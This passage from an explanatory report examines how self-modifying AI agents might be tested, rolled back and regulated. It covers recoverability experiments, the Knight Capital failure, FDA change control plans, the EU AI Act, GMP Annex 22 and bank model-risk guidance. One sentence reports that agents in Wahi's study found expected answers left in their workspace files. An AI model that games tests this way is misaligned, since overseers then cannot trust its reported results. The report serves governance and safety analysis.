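The change is recoverable if the restored state ŝ matches the original state s with at least a required probability over the range of states in which the change might run. The change must also declare every part of the harness it affects. Declared parts need only match in meaning, so a restored file may have a new timestamp, but everything else must match exactly.

The experiment required the undo to work with a probability of at least 0.85. Each change ran in 40 hidden states, half of which had an unfamiliar structure, and the undo had to work in at least 19 of the 20 states in each half. A threshold of 0.85 would allow an undo that fails in about one state in seven, which is too often for a hospital.

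An open model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote one change for each of 600 tasks, together with its capture and undo steps. Of these changes, 478 did what the task required, and the usual test for improvement would have accepted all of them, but 197 of the 478 (41%) were not recoverable.

The model then had up to four attempts to repair the capture and undo steps of the 197, while the change itself stayed fixed. The experiment varied the feedback on failed attempts, which was either general or specific about which values were wrong. It also varied the set of commands for undoing changes. The basic set covered settings, prompts, tools and routing, and the extended set added files, connections and the order of processing steps.

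| Feedback | Basic commands | Extended commands |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0 of 197 repaired | 180 of 197 repaired |
| Specific | 38 of 197 repaired | 167 of 197 repaired |

Most failures therefore came from missing commands. Even a separate program with privileged information could undo only 48 of the 197 changes with the basic set of commands, so more attempts by the model could not have helped much. With the extended set, specific feedback made results slightly worse, but this did not happen with a second model.

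Success in a few visible test states was also a poor guide to whether a repair worked. On 300 new tasks, using twenty visible test states instead of two cut false acceptances from 16.8% to zero, but successful repairs fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

For a harness made of text, saving a copy works better than generating an undo procedure. The study tested both methods by removing one change while keeping later ones. When the later change affected a different part of the harness, restoring a saved copy of the part affected by the earlier change worked in all 300 tasks, and the generated procedure worked in 243. When both changes affected the same part, the copy worked in 159 tasks and the procedure in 131. The procedure never worked in a task where the copy failed.

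The lender should therefore keep every complete version and prefer restoring an earlier one to removing a single edit from the middle of the history. Removing version 15's edit while keeping those of versions 16 and 17 creates a new combination that has to pass the gate.

*EvoUndo* covers only the harness. Its tests exclude outside services, and it leaves irreversible effects to compensation. A change can therefore meet the condition even if it has already caused the system to send a thousand incorrect letters.

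### A gate, a rollback and no protection

In an April 2026 robot study, Qin and colleagues compared a gate before release with rollback after release. A simulated two-armed robot learned to put a peg into a hole, and its skill modules received further training in each of 13 rounds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers replaced the newly trained modules with damaged ones, made by adding random noise to their parameters. Four runs with different random seeds gave twelve faults for each method.

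The gate tested the new and current versions on 30 attempts each and accepted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. The rollback method released every new version, then restored the previous one if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The third method also released every new version but never restored an earlier one.

| Method | Damaged versions | Average drop in performance at the fault | Undamaged versions rejected or reversed |
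|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 12 of 12 rejected | None | 22.5% |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 reversed | 17.6% | None |
| No protection | All stayed in use | 14.5% | None |

The gate's perfect score is weak evidence of how well gates work in general. Qin and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that the damage would clearly exceed the 10% limit, and the measured losses ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%. Only a very unlucky sample of attempts could have let such a version through. The researchers acknowledge that this calibration nearly guaranteed the result. The experiment does not show how the gate would handle a loss of 8%, which its rule permits.

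Rollback can act only after a bad version is in use, so the robot performed worse before the rollback. Rollback also didn't shorten the average recovery, which took about 0.9 rounds with or without it because the next round of training usually repaired the damage. However, one case without rollback never recovered during the run.

The three faults that rollback missed all occurred in the same run, where performance fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4% on the detector's measure, short of the 15% needed to trigger it. The detector could also miss a slow decline, as does a gate that compares each version only with the one before it. If performance fell by 5% every round, each result would be only about 10% below the median of the last three, so the detector would never trigger.

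The gate also rejected more than a fifth of the undamaged candidates. The rate was zero in two runs and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of the rejected candidates may have been worse, because ordinary training can also do damage, but nobody established which ones were.

The gate can stop large faults before they affect anyone, and monitoring after release can find some that the stored cases missed. The old version needs testing too, because a restored skill may no longer suit a robot whose surroundings have changed, and version 14 may contradict a lending policy that took effect after the lender replaced that version.

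### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a faulty software release. Knight had installed the change in stages, and when the release failed, it removed the change, which made the failure worse. The case shows that releasing a change in stages and undoing it do not always limit the damage. It is not evidence about how self-modifying AI behaves, because the software was conventional and people made every change to it.

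The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes a fault in Knight's order router in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, also did this, and it stopped once the smaller orders had filled the original. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed shares, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even after the original was filled.

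In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code reused an order marker that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few of its eight servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth, and no second person checked. A limited release tests a change only if real cases reach the changed part. The exchange's program had not yet begun, so live trading could hardly have revealed the missed server during the staged release.

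On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the marker activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting the shares already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading over that period.

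While trying to stop this, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders with the reused marker kept arriving, and they now activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The fault in the old code had been harmless before the release because nothing sent that marker. The rollback left the old code processing the new orders, a combination Knight had never tested.

The same thing can happen to a self-modifying system. Suppose version 15 of the lender's agent saves the status "returns accepted" in applicants' files, and an unused rule in version 14 treats that phrase as an instruction to pay. Restoring version 14 would then pay people whom nobody had approved. To find such a fault, the lender would have to test version 14 on files that version 15 has changed.

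Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A program that compared the code on all eight servers could have found the one that differed.

### Limits that do not depend on the version

Knight might have contained the failure without understanding it, if something had stopped the orders. A rule that required such limits was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to a market. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of its staff, the broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block an order before it enters the market if

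- it would take a customer or the broker past a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is outside set bounds, either alone or together with other orders over a short period; or
- it appears to duplicate another order.

The rule covers orders from people and from programs. If any electronic system takes part in a trade, the pre-trade checks must also be automatic. The broker chooses the amounts but should be able to justify them, and must keep direct control of the checks, with a narrow exception for some regulatory ones. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

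Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no automatic control connected that limit to the order router, and the final positions came to about $6.65 billion. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts and did not display account limits, so staff had to remember them. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

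Such a limit is useful for a self-modifying system because it works whichever version is running. During a staged release or a rollback, several versions may act at once, and nobody may yet know which is at fault. The lender could cap the total it pays out per hour and the number of payments per applicant, in code that the agent cannot change. When the system reaches a cap, it should stop paying and call someone, who can then look for the fault without more money being lost. The SEC found that Knight lacked the clear guidance its staff needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

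These caps catch errors that push volume too high. An agent that wrongly refuses ten more applications a day would stay well within them, so the lender would have to review a sample of decisions to find those refusals.

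## Changes approved in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

If a regulator had to approve every new version separately, a system that revises itself each week would spend most of its time awaiting approval. US medical-device law and the EU's AI Act both provide a way to approve changes in advance. A *predetermined change* is one whose limits and test were approved before the system went into use.

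An advance approval has to cover the permitted range, the test, and what happens if a change fails the test or leaves the range. For the lender's formula that resets the threshold for human review every Monday, the range might be 0.60 to 0.80, and the test might be that a new threshold breaks no more than 1% of the protected cases. If a new threshold fails either condition, the old one stays in force and the credit department investigates. The lender should write this rule down in advance too, because otherwise staff will decide whether to make an exception after seeing a result they like.

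### The FDA's change control plan

A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a statute has waived this requirement for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the agency authorises together with the device.

FDA's nonbinding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for AI software should contain. The August 2025 edition replaced it and recommends the same three parts. FDA's website still listed that edition as final in February 2026. A separate guidance for all types of device, FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, was still a draft in May 2026.

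The 2024 edition describes the three parts in detail:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it, its expected effect on the device and how often updates will come. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The *modification protocol* gives the method for each change, from collecting data and retraining the model to testing the result and informing users. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance.
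- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of all of them.

A plan may cover improvements in the device's measured performance, new sources of the same kind of input (such as another make of scanner), or better results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. It may not change the device's intended use.

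The impact assessment covers changes that are safe alone but unsafe together. This is manageable for a short list, since ten planned changes form only 45 pairs. It would not work for an agent that writes its own edits, because nobody can assess how two edits will interact before either is written.

### A patient monitor with fewer false alarms

One hypothetical example in the guidance is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

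FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original version detects 90% of episodes, the margin is three percentage points, and a retrained version detects 89% in a test. If the original's 90% is treated as exact, the lower end of the retrained version's 95% confidence interval must not fall below 87%. With 500 test episodes, the lower end is 86.3%, and the manufacturer may not release the new version. With 2,000 episodes, it is 87.6%, and the version passes if false alarms have also fallen significantly. The plan therefore has to say how the manufacturer will choose the number of test cases.

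Under the guidance, manufacturers should test each new version against both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original limits the total loss of performance across updates and so prevents the bio-creep that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated.

The statute contains a similar safeguard. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. Makers can use a changed version for comparison only after the agency clears it in a later application.

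In a second scenario, the retrained monitor has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can now also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new application if it wants to advertise this ability, even though the new version is no worse on any planned measure.

### Automatic updates and differences between hospitals

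A plan has to state whether changes will be installed automatically, with human involvement, or through a combination of the two. FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but commits to little more. It notes that they add complexity, suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them, and recommends discussing them with the agency before submitting an application.

There is little experience to draw on. When the 2024 guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* summarises research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most makers of AI devices did not use these plans from 2023 to 2025. The guidance is therefore better evidence of what the agency might permit than of how safe automatic changes are in practice.

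The plan also has to specify whether every device will receive the same change. If hospitals may have different versions, it must describe the local conditions that justify the difference. In the guidance's example, software recommends settings for a ventilator, and the plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition at individual sites. The manufacturer installs the new model only where it applies, and the labelling has to show users which version they have.

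Local versions make testing harder because each one needs its own evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% requires 59 error-free cases. A hospital that treats twenty such patients a year would need three years to collect them, unless the manufacturer can justify using cases from elsewhere.

### When the plan does not cover a change

The ventilator's manufacturer also runs into trouble with a change that is in its plan. It retrains the model as intended but has to determine the correct answers for the test by a different method from the one the protocol describes. It then needs a new application, even though the change itself is the planned one. The guidance distinguishes these cases:

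| Situation | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| The change is in the plan and follows the protocol | Make the change and document it |
| The change is in the plan but departs from the protocol | In most cases, submit a new application first |
| The change is not in the plan | Follow the ordinary rules, which require a new application for a significant change |
| The plan itself changes | Generally, submit a new application |

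Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe a similar decision flowchart in the August 2025 edition. Departing from a plan can lead the agency to seek a court order or seize devices.

If a change fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Otherwise, it could repeat the test until a bad change passed by luck.

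### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a high-risk system goes on the market. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment.

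Article 43(4), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

An agent with a frozen model may still count as learning. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an edit to the agent's instructions as well as an update to its weights. It is less clear whether an edit is automatic if a person has to approve it, but that may not matter much, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes of any kind.

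For credit scoring, Article 43(2) lets the provider carry out the assessment without an outside body. This differs greatly from the FDA's procedure. A lender that builds its own agent would both write the plan for its changes and decide whether the plan is good enough, although an authority could challenge it later.

It is also uncertain how small a change can be and still count. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a retailer's system for ranking job applicants. The personnel department uses the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE also says that revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities could affect compliance.

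Under this reading, the lender's switch from payslips to tax returns could count as a substantial modification if the lender had not planned for it. The purpose is still credit assessment, but the edit may affect accuracy for self-employed applicants. If the lender rents the agent from a vendor and makes such a modification, the lender becomes the provider of the modified system and takes over the provider's duties.

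In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that they list which changes count as substantial and which do not, like the existing lists for medical software. It also points out that providers can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad assessment avoids repeat assessments, which gives a provider that assesses itself a reason to describe its future changes loosely.

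The high-risk obligations do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There are now two starting dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment or education.
- **2 August 2028** for AI that is itself a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. This includes many medical devices.

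The Commission had proposed that when the obligations started should depend on whether guidance and harmonised standards, the technical standards providers can follow to show compliance, were available. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so providers may have to comply before all the standards are ready.

Medical devices must also satisfy the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the two laws' assessment rules apply together to devices that continue to learn. A manufacturer cannot assume that a change exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act is also exempt under the Medical Device Regulation.

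### Logs, oversight and feedback loops

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a possible substantial modification. It does not require a hash chain or the ten fields of a complete change record.

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. Six months may be too short if an applicant challenges a refusal a year later. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation available for ten years, so the lender would be wise to keep its record of changes for the same period.

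Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every edit, but frequent edits make oversight harder. For example, a loan officer who has learned where version 14 goes wrong may now be supervising version 31, which may make different errors.

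Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the lender's agent stores a note that self-employed applicants overstate their income. It refuses more of them, saves summaries of those refusals, and later reads the summaries as further evidence for the note. An admission gate will not detect this if its stored answers come from the agent's own past decisions. The lender needs answers from another source, such as loan officers who have not seen the agent's notes.

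### Can a self-modifying system be predetermined?

Akhtyamov argues that a system can meet Article 43(4) if its set of possible edits, library of replacement parts and admission rule are all fixed. The provider can then write all three into the technical documentation before the system goes into use. This is plausible for the simulated credit screen, which had only about 1,300 possible settings.

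However, Article 43(4) covers changes to the system *and its performance*. The admission rule compares each version only with the previous one, so a provider that describes only this rule has not specified how poorly the system might perform after a hundred accepted changes. The provider also needs to specify a minimum performance relative to the version in the initial assessment, as in the FDA's example of the patient monitor.

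A bigger difficulty is that the simulated repairs depend on relabelling the stored cases after a supervisor reinterprets the law. The possible edits stay the same, but the correct answers change, and nobody could have documented the new answers in advance. The ventilator manufacturer in the FDA's example needed a new application because it changed how it determined the correct answers. A lender could reduce the problem by planning who may write a new rule, who checks it and how the relabelling works. It is unclear whether an EU authority would accept this as a predetermined change.

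### Free-text instructions

A provider cannot list the possible edits if the agent may write any sentence. Even with a vocabulary of a thousand words, there are 10¹⁵⁰ sequences of fifty words. The provider could specify a maximum length in the documentation, but that would not help anyone predict what the agent will do.

However, the number of possible edits does not determine whether they can be approved in advance. The FDA's guidance allows a manufacturer to plan the retraining of a patient monitor, even though nobody can list the weights it might end up with. The monitor outputs only an alarm or no alarm, so its sensitivity and false-alarm rate capture much of what could go wrong. But a new sentence in the instructions of an agent with tools may change which records it opens, whom it contacts and what it remembers. A test of loan decisions alone would miss these changes.

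The lender could narrow the range with a template: "If an applicant has no payslips, accept [one, two or three] years of [tax returns, bank statements or audited accounts] instead." This allows nine sentences, and the lender can test each one before the system goes into use. Candidate B, which accepts two years of tax returns, is one of the nine. Candidate A would never reach the gate, because the template doesn't allow its instruction not to turn anyone down for missing payslips.

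Alternatively, the lender could leave the wording unrestricted and use code to limit its effects. The agent might only read documents and propose a decision, while code it cannot edit controls payments and access to records. The plan would then specify what the agent may do instead of which sentences it may use. This makes unrestricted wording much easier to defend, but the lender would still have to test for wrongful refusals, which no such limit would prevent.

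### Approving a procedure and approving its results

Under the FDA's system, approving a plan comes close to approving its results. A later application has to summarise the changes made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. It can do this because it has already reviewed each planned modification along with the method. If it approved only the test a change must pass, it would have to accept any change that passed.

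It would also mean accepting useless changes that pass the gate by luck. The approval should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence as that number grows. It should also lapse if the lender replaces the evaluator, because the approved test would no longer be in use.

An approved change can also cause harm outside the system that the approval covers. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first system's provider retrains it under a plan approved in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate.

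Suppose the alarm system monitors patients more closely if their estimated risk is at least 15%. An elderly patient who used to score 18% now scores 13%, so the alarm system becomes less sensitive for that patient. The new estimate may be correct, but the makers of the alarm system chose and tested the 15% threshold using the old scores. The alarm system can therefore get worse even though nobody has changed it, and even if no single update counts as a substantial modification. A plan for the first system should name the systems that use its output and require a test of the whole chain.

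### How the credit design maps to the Act

Akhtyamov goes through the Act's other requirements and states how much evidence there is for each. The mapping is "a design argument, not a compliance opinion". Its main entries are as follows:

| Requirement | Part of the design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predetermined changes (Articles 3 and 43) | Fixed edits, library and admission rule | The code enforces the limits |
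| Logging (Article 12) | The gate writes an entry before each change takes effect | Tested in the simulation |
| Accuracy and feedback loops (Article 15) | Regression test, separate audit cases and a count of missed flags | Measured, but the audit is weak |
| Change management (Article 17) | The gate is the only way to release a change | The simulation counted rejections by reason |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People write the rules and handle cases that the system passes on | Design only |
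| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Error rates for successive groups of cases | Simulation only |
| Checks for bias in data (Article 10) | None | None |

The entry for human oversight is weaker than it looks because nobody in the simulation approved a change, overrode a decision or stopped the system. The simulation therefore provides no evidence on whether a person could do these things in time.

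Akhtyamov acknowledges that the experiment could not show whether an edit harmed one group more than another, because the simulated cases contain no protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin. The admission rule could easily miss such harm. With a tolerance of 1%, the lender's gate lets a change break four of its 400 protected cases. If all four belong to a group with twenty cases, the change passes even though it breaks a fifth of that group's correct decisions.

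A separate limit for each group would help, but the lender would need to know who belongs to which group and have enough cases from each. In its guidance, the FDA at least asks manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they will evaluate and how they will detect changes in performance within them.

No examiner has reviewed the log, the documentation or the mapping. Akhtyamov says the design aims for a gate that a regulator could accept, but does not claim that any regulator has accepted it.

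## Domains that require frozen models or have no settled rules for agents

US medical-device law and the EU's AI Act let a provider plan changes in advance. In other fields, some authorities require that a model not change while it is in use, and some of these also require the same output for the same input. Other authorities have issued guidance that does not cover agents.

These positions are easy to confuse because an agent that edits its own instructions can conflict with all of them at once. Other systems show how the positions differ. A language model with fixed weights and instructions does not change in use, yet it may give different answers to the same question. The lender's formula that resets the review threshold every Monday changes the system in use, but it always gives the same result for the same data.

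Excluding language models from guidance has different effects in different domains. European drug inspectors' draft guidance excludes them and adds that factories should not use them for anything critical. US bank supervisors' guidance also excludes them, but banks may use them and have to work out their own controls.

### Drug factories and the draft Annex 22

*Good manufacturing practice* (GMP) is the set of rules for making medicines. In July 2025, the EU and PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, released *Annex 22*, a draft addition on AI, for comment. It covers models that learned from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For example, a factory might photograph every vial of an injectable drug and use a trained model to reject those that contain glass particles.

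For such critical uses, the draft accepts only models that are static (they do not adapt during use by taking in new data) and deterministic (they give identical outputs for identical inputs).

The requirement for identical output applies only to identical input. The camera never takes exactly the same photograph twice, so even a deterministic model may give a different verdict on the same vial if it passes the camera at another angle. The requirement is useful in later investigations. If a patient's vial turns out to contain glass, the factory can run the stored photograph through the same model and reproduce its verdict.

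The draft bases its exclusion of generative AI and large language models on its requirements that models be frozen and give repeatable output. That reasoning is weak, since a factory can freeze a model it hosts itself and make its output repeatable with arithmetic routines like those of Thinking Machines Lab. But the draft also excludes language models by name, so a model that met both requirements would still be outside its scope. In non-critical work, such as drafting training material, a factory may use a language model if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

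The definition of a static model is less clear for systems that change something other than weights. The glossary defines it by whether the model's parameters have their final values, and the scope paragraph by whether performance adapts to new data. Suppose the vial model stays frozen, but a formula resets its rejection threshold every week using recent photographs. The model might pass under the glossary if the threshold does not count as a parameter. But the system still adapts to new data, so an inspector who follows the scope paragraph would probably object. The FDA or the AI Act might allow the same formula as a planned change.

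### How a frozen model can still improve

Annex 22 would let a factory update its model under *change control*, which requires the factory to document every change and decide whether the model needs a new test. The factory must fully justify any decision not to retest. Under these rules, it could collect photographs for six months, retrain the model elsewhere, test it and release it as a new version.

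Change control also covers the surrounding system, the process and any physical objects that the model uses as input. If the factory buys vials from a new supplier, the glass may reflect light differently, so the factory has to consider retesting the model even though the model hasn't changed. The factory also has to monitor the model's performance and check whether incoming photographs still resemble the ones the factory planned for.

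The rules on test data are stricter than the practices in most research on self-modifying agents. Nobody may use the test data to develop, train or validate the model. If the factory takes the test photographs from a larger collection, it must set them aside before training starts, and the developers must never have had access to them. The factory logs all access, keeps no copies elsewhere, and records when and how many times it has used the data.

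The ban on copies would have prevented one of Wahi's failures, in which agents found the expected answers in files left in their workspace. The usage count helps an inspector judge whether a candidate may have passed by luck, although the draft does not limit how often a factory may reuse a test set. The access rules refer to employees, but a factory that lets an agent propose changes would have to apply those rules to the agent too.

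The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, which is hard to show for rare defects. Suppose human inspectors catch 90% of vials with glass in them, and the model catches 56 of 60 in a test. That is 93%, but a 95% confidence interval extends down to about 84%, below the inspectors' rate. The draft asks for enough cases in each subgroup, so the factory would need to test more vials with glass in them. A total score over thousands of good vials would not make up for having too few.

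Finally, the factory must use effective measures to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model, but the draft does not prescribe a method. Comparing digests would work for the vial model, but for an agent the comparison would also have to cover its instructions, tools and stored notes.

### The European Medicines Agency reopens the question

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the exclusion. Replies to the 2025 consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI and language models, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's page for its workshop of 30 June and 1 July 2026. The page does not give figures or name the respondents. In February 2026, EMA agreed to pass further industry comments to the people reviewing the consultation (EMA, 2026).

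Experts presented evidence on the first day of the workshop, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. Several of EMA's questions apply directly to self-modifying systems:

- How should a factory validate a model that adapts?
- How can *guardrails*, meaning controls that block or catch bad outputs, remain effective when the model behind them changes?
- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight is enough?
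- What happens if the guardrails run on a supplier's computers, outside the manufacturer's control?

EMA also asked about uses where faults are hard to detect but have a high impact on the patient. The vial model is an example, because a nurse may not see a small glass particle before an injection.

EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from industry associations. EFPIA, the European drug makers' federation, had three: regulatory routes for adaptive models, the limits of risk control, and human oversight. The open session was therefore better suited to learning what manufacturers want and how they would control it than to independently testing whether the controls work.

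No final text seems to exist yet. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. In August, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's guide, still described the annex as unadopted. According to Scilife, another vendor, the workshop did not amend the July 2025 draft. The exclusion is therefore still a proposal, and a factory planning a system now cannot know whether the final annex will keep it.

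### Aircraft and industrial safety systems

Aviation authorities have mostly started with models that stop learning before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 concept paper covers models that learn during development and are then frozen, and it leaves learning in operation for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which is static in use, from *learning* AI, which continues to change. It treats them separately because a test before approval can cover a learned system, while a learning system also needs assurance during operation. Neither document permanently bans systems that learn in operation.

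Learning in operation is difficult to approve because the models in a fleet become different from one another. Suppose 300 aircraft use a camera model to find the runway, and each model learns from its own landings. If one mistakes a road for a runway a year later, engineers have to examine the other 299 to find out whether they would do the same. If the aircraft only collect images, the manufacturer can train one new model, test it and install it on every aircraft.

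IEC 61508 is the main general standard for safety electronics in industrial control. It defines four *safety integrity levels*, which get stricter from 1 to 4. The 2010 edition lists *dynamic reconfiguration* among the techniques for software architecture and marks it as not recommended at levels 2 to 4. At level 1, it makes no recommendation for or against the technique. Designers can still use a technique marked "not recommended", but they have to justify the choice.

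In the standard, dynamic reconfiguration means moving software functions onto the remaining hardware after a fault. The entry was not written for agents that rewrite their own instructions, but the objection probably applies even more strongly to them, because reconfiguration after a hardware fault at least chooses among arrangements that engineers can list in advance. The standard does allow planned modifications, which need an authorised request, an analysis of their effects and renewed testing.

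The required reliability is a more direct reason to freeze the software. A safety function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency valve, must fail on fewer than one demand in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 4. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, takes about 300, 3,000 and 30,000 demands respectively without a failure. If the software changes every night and each change restarts the count, the evidence never accumulates. The team would have to prove that an edit cannot affect the safety function, or keep that function in separate code that the agent cannot reach.

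In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. They advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems, though the advice is not legally binding. It concerns who makes the decision, so a language model could still summarise maintenance reports for an engineer, provided that it cannot open a valve or change the conditions under which the valve opens.

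### US banks: excluded but not forbidden

Since 2011, US banks had followed supervisory guidance on the models behind their decisions. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, contains the new text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, announces the same guidance and withdraws a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

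The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender were a US bank, its tools would probably divide as follows:

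| The lender's tool | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that refuses anyone without three payslips | No | A fixed rule with no statistical theory |
| A formula that estimates the chance of repayment | Yes | A statistical estimate |
| An agent that reads tax returns and screens applicants | No | Agentic AI |
| A program of plain rules that the agent wrote | Probably not | The program is deterministic, and its author is an agent |

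The last row leaves a gap, because a bank could have an agent write its lending rules and fixed code apply them, and perhaps neither the agent nor the code would count as a model. Excluding fixed rules makes sense when people wrote and understand them, but less so when a program generates new ones every week.

A mixed system is partly covered. Suppose the agent extracts an applicant's income from a tax return and passes it to the repayment formula. The formula is a model, and its risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs. If the agent edits its instructions and starts reading gross income as net income, the formula's estimates become wrong although nobody changed the formula. Anyone validating the formula properly would have to trace the income figure back to the agent.

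Even for covered models, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of model risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the new text places less weight on the independence of model validators. It still calls for *effective challenge*, a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. The guidance should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

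### What still applies to a bank's agents

The footnote that excludes agents also tells banks to use their general risk management and governance to choose suitable controls. A bank that uses an agent to refuse an applicant must still obey consumer-protection law and give the required reasons. It also remains responsible for its suppliers. If it trades shares, the pre-trade limits in Rule 15c3-5 apply to an agent's orders too.

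*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects to the agencies' failure to replace a framework that fitted agents badly, rather than to its withdrawal. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents, and that a written policy isn't enough unless someone can show that staff follow it. Reporting from later that year supports the point about examiners. In October, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three agencies were asking banks how they limit, approve, audit and shut down agents, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

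In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request collects opinions and creates no duties. Another Reuters report, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as planned in June. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

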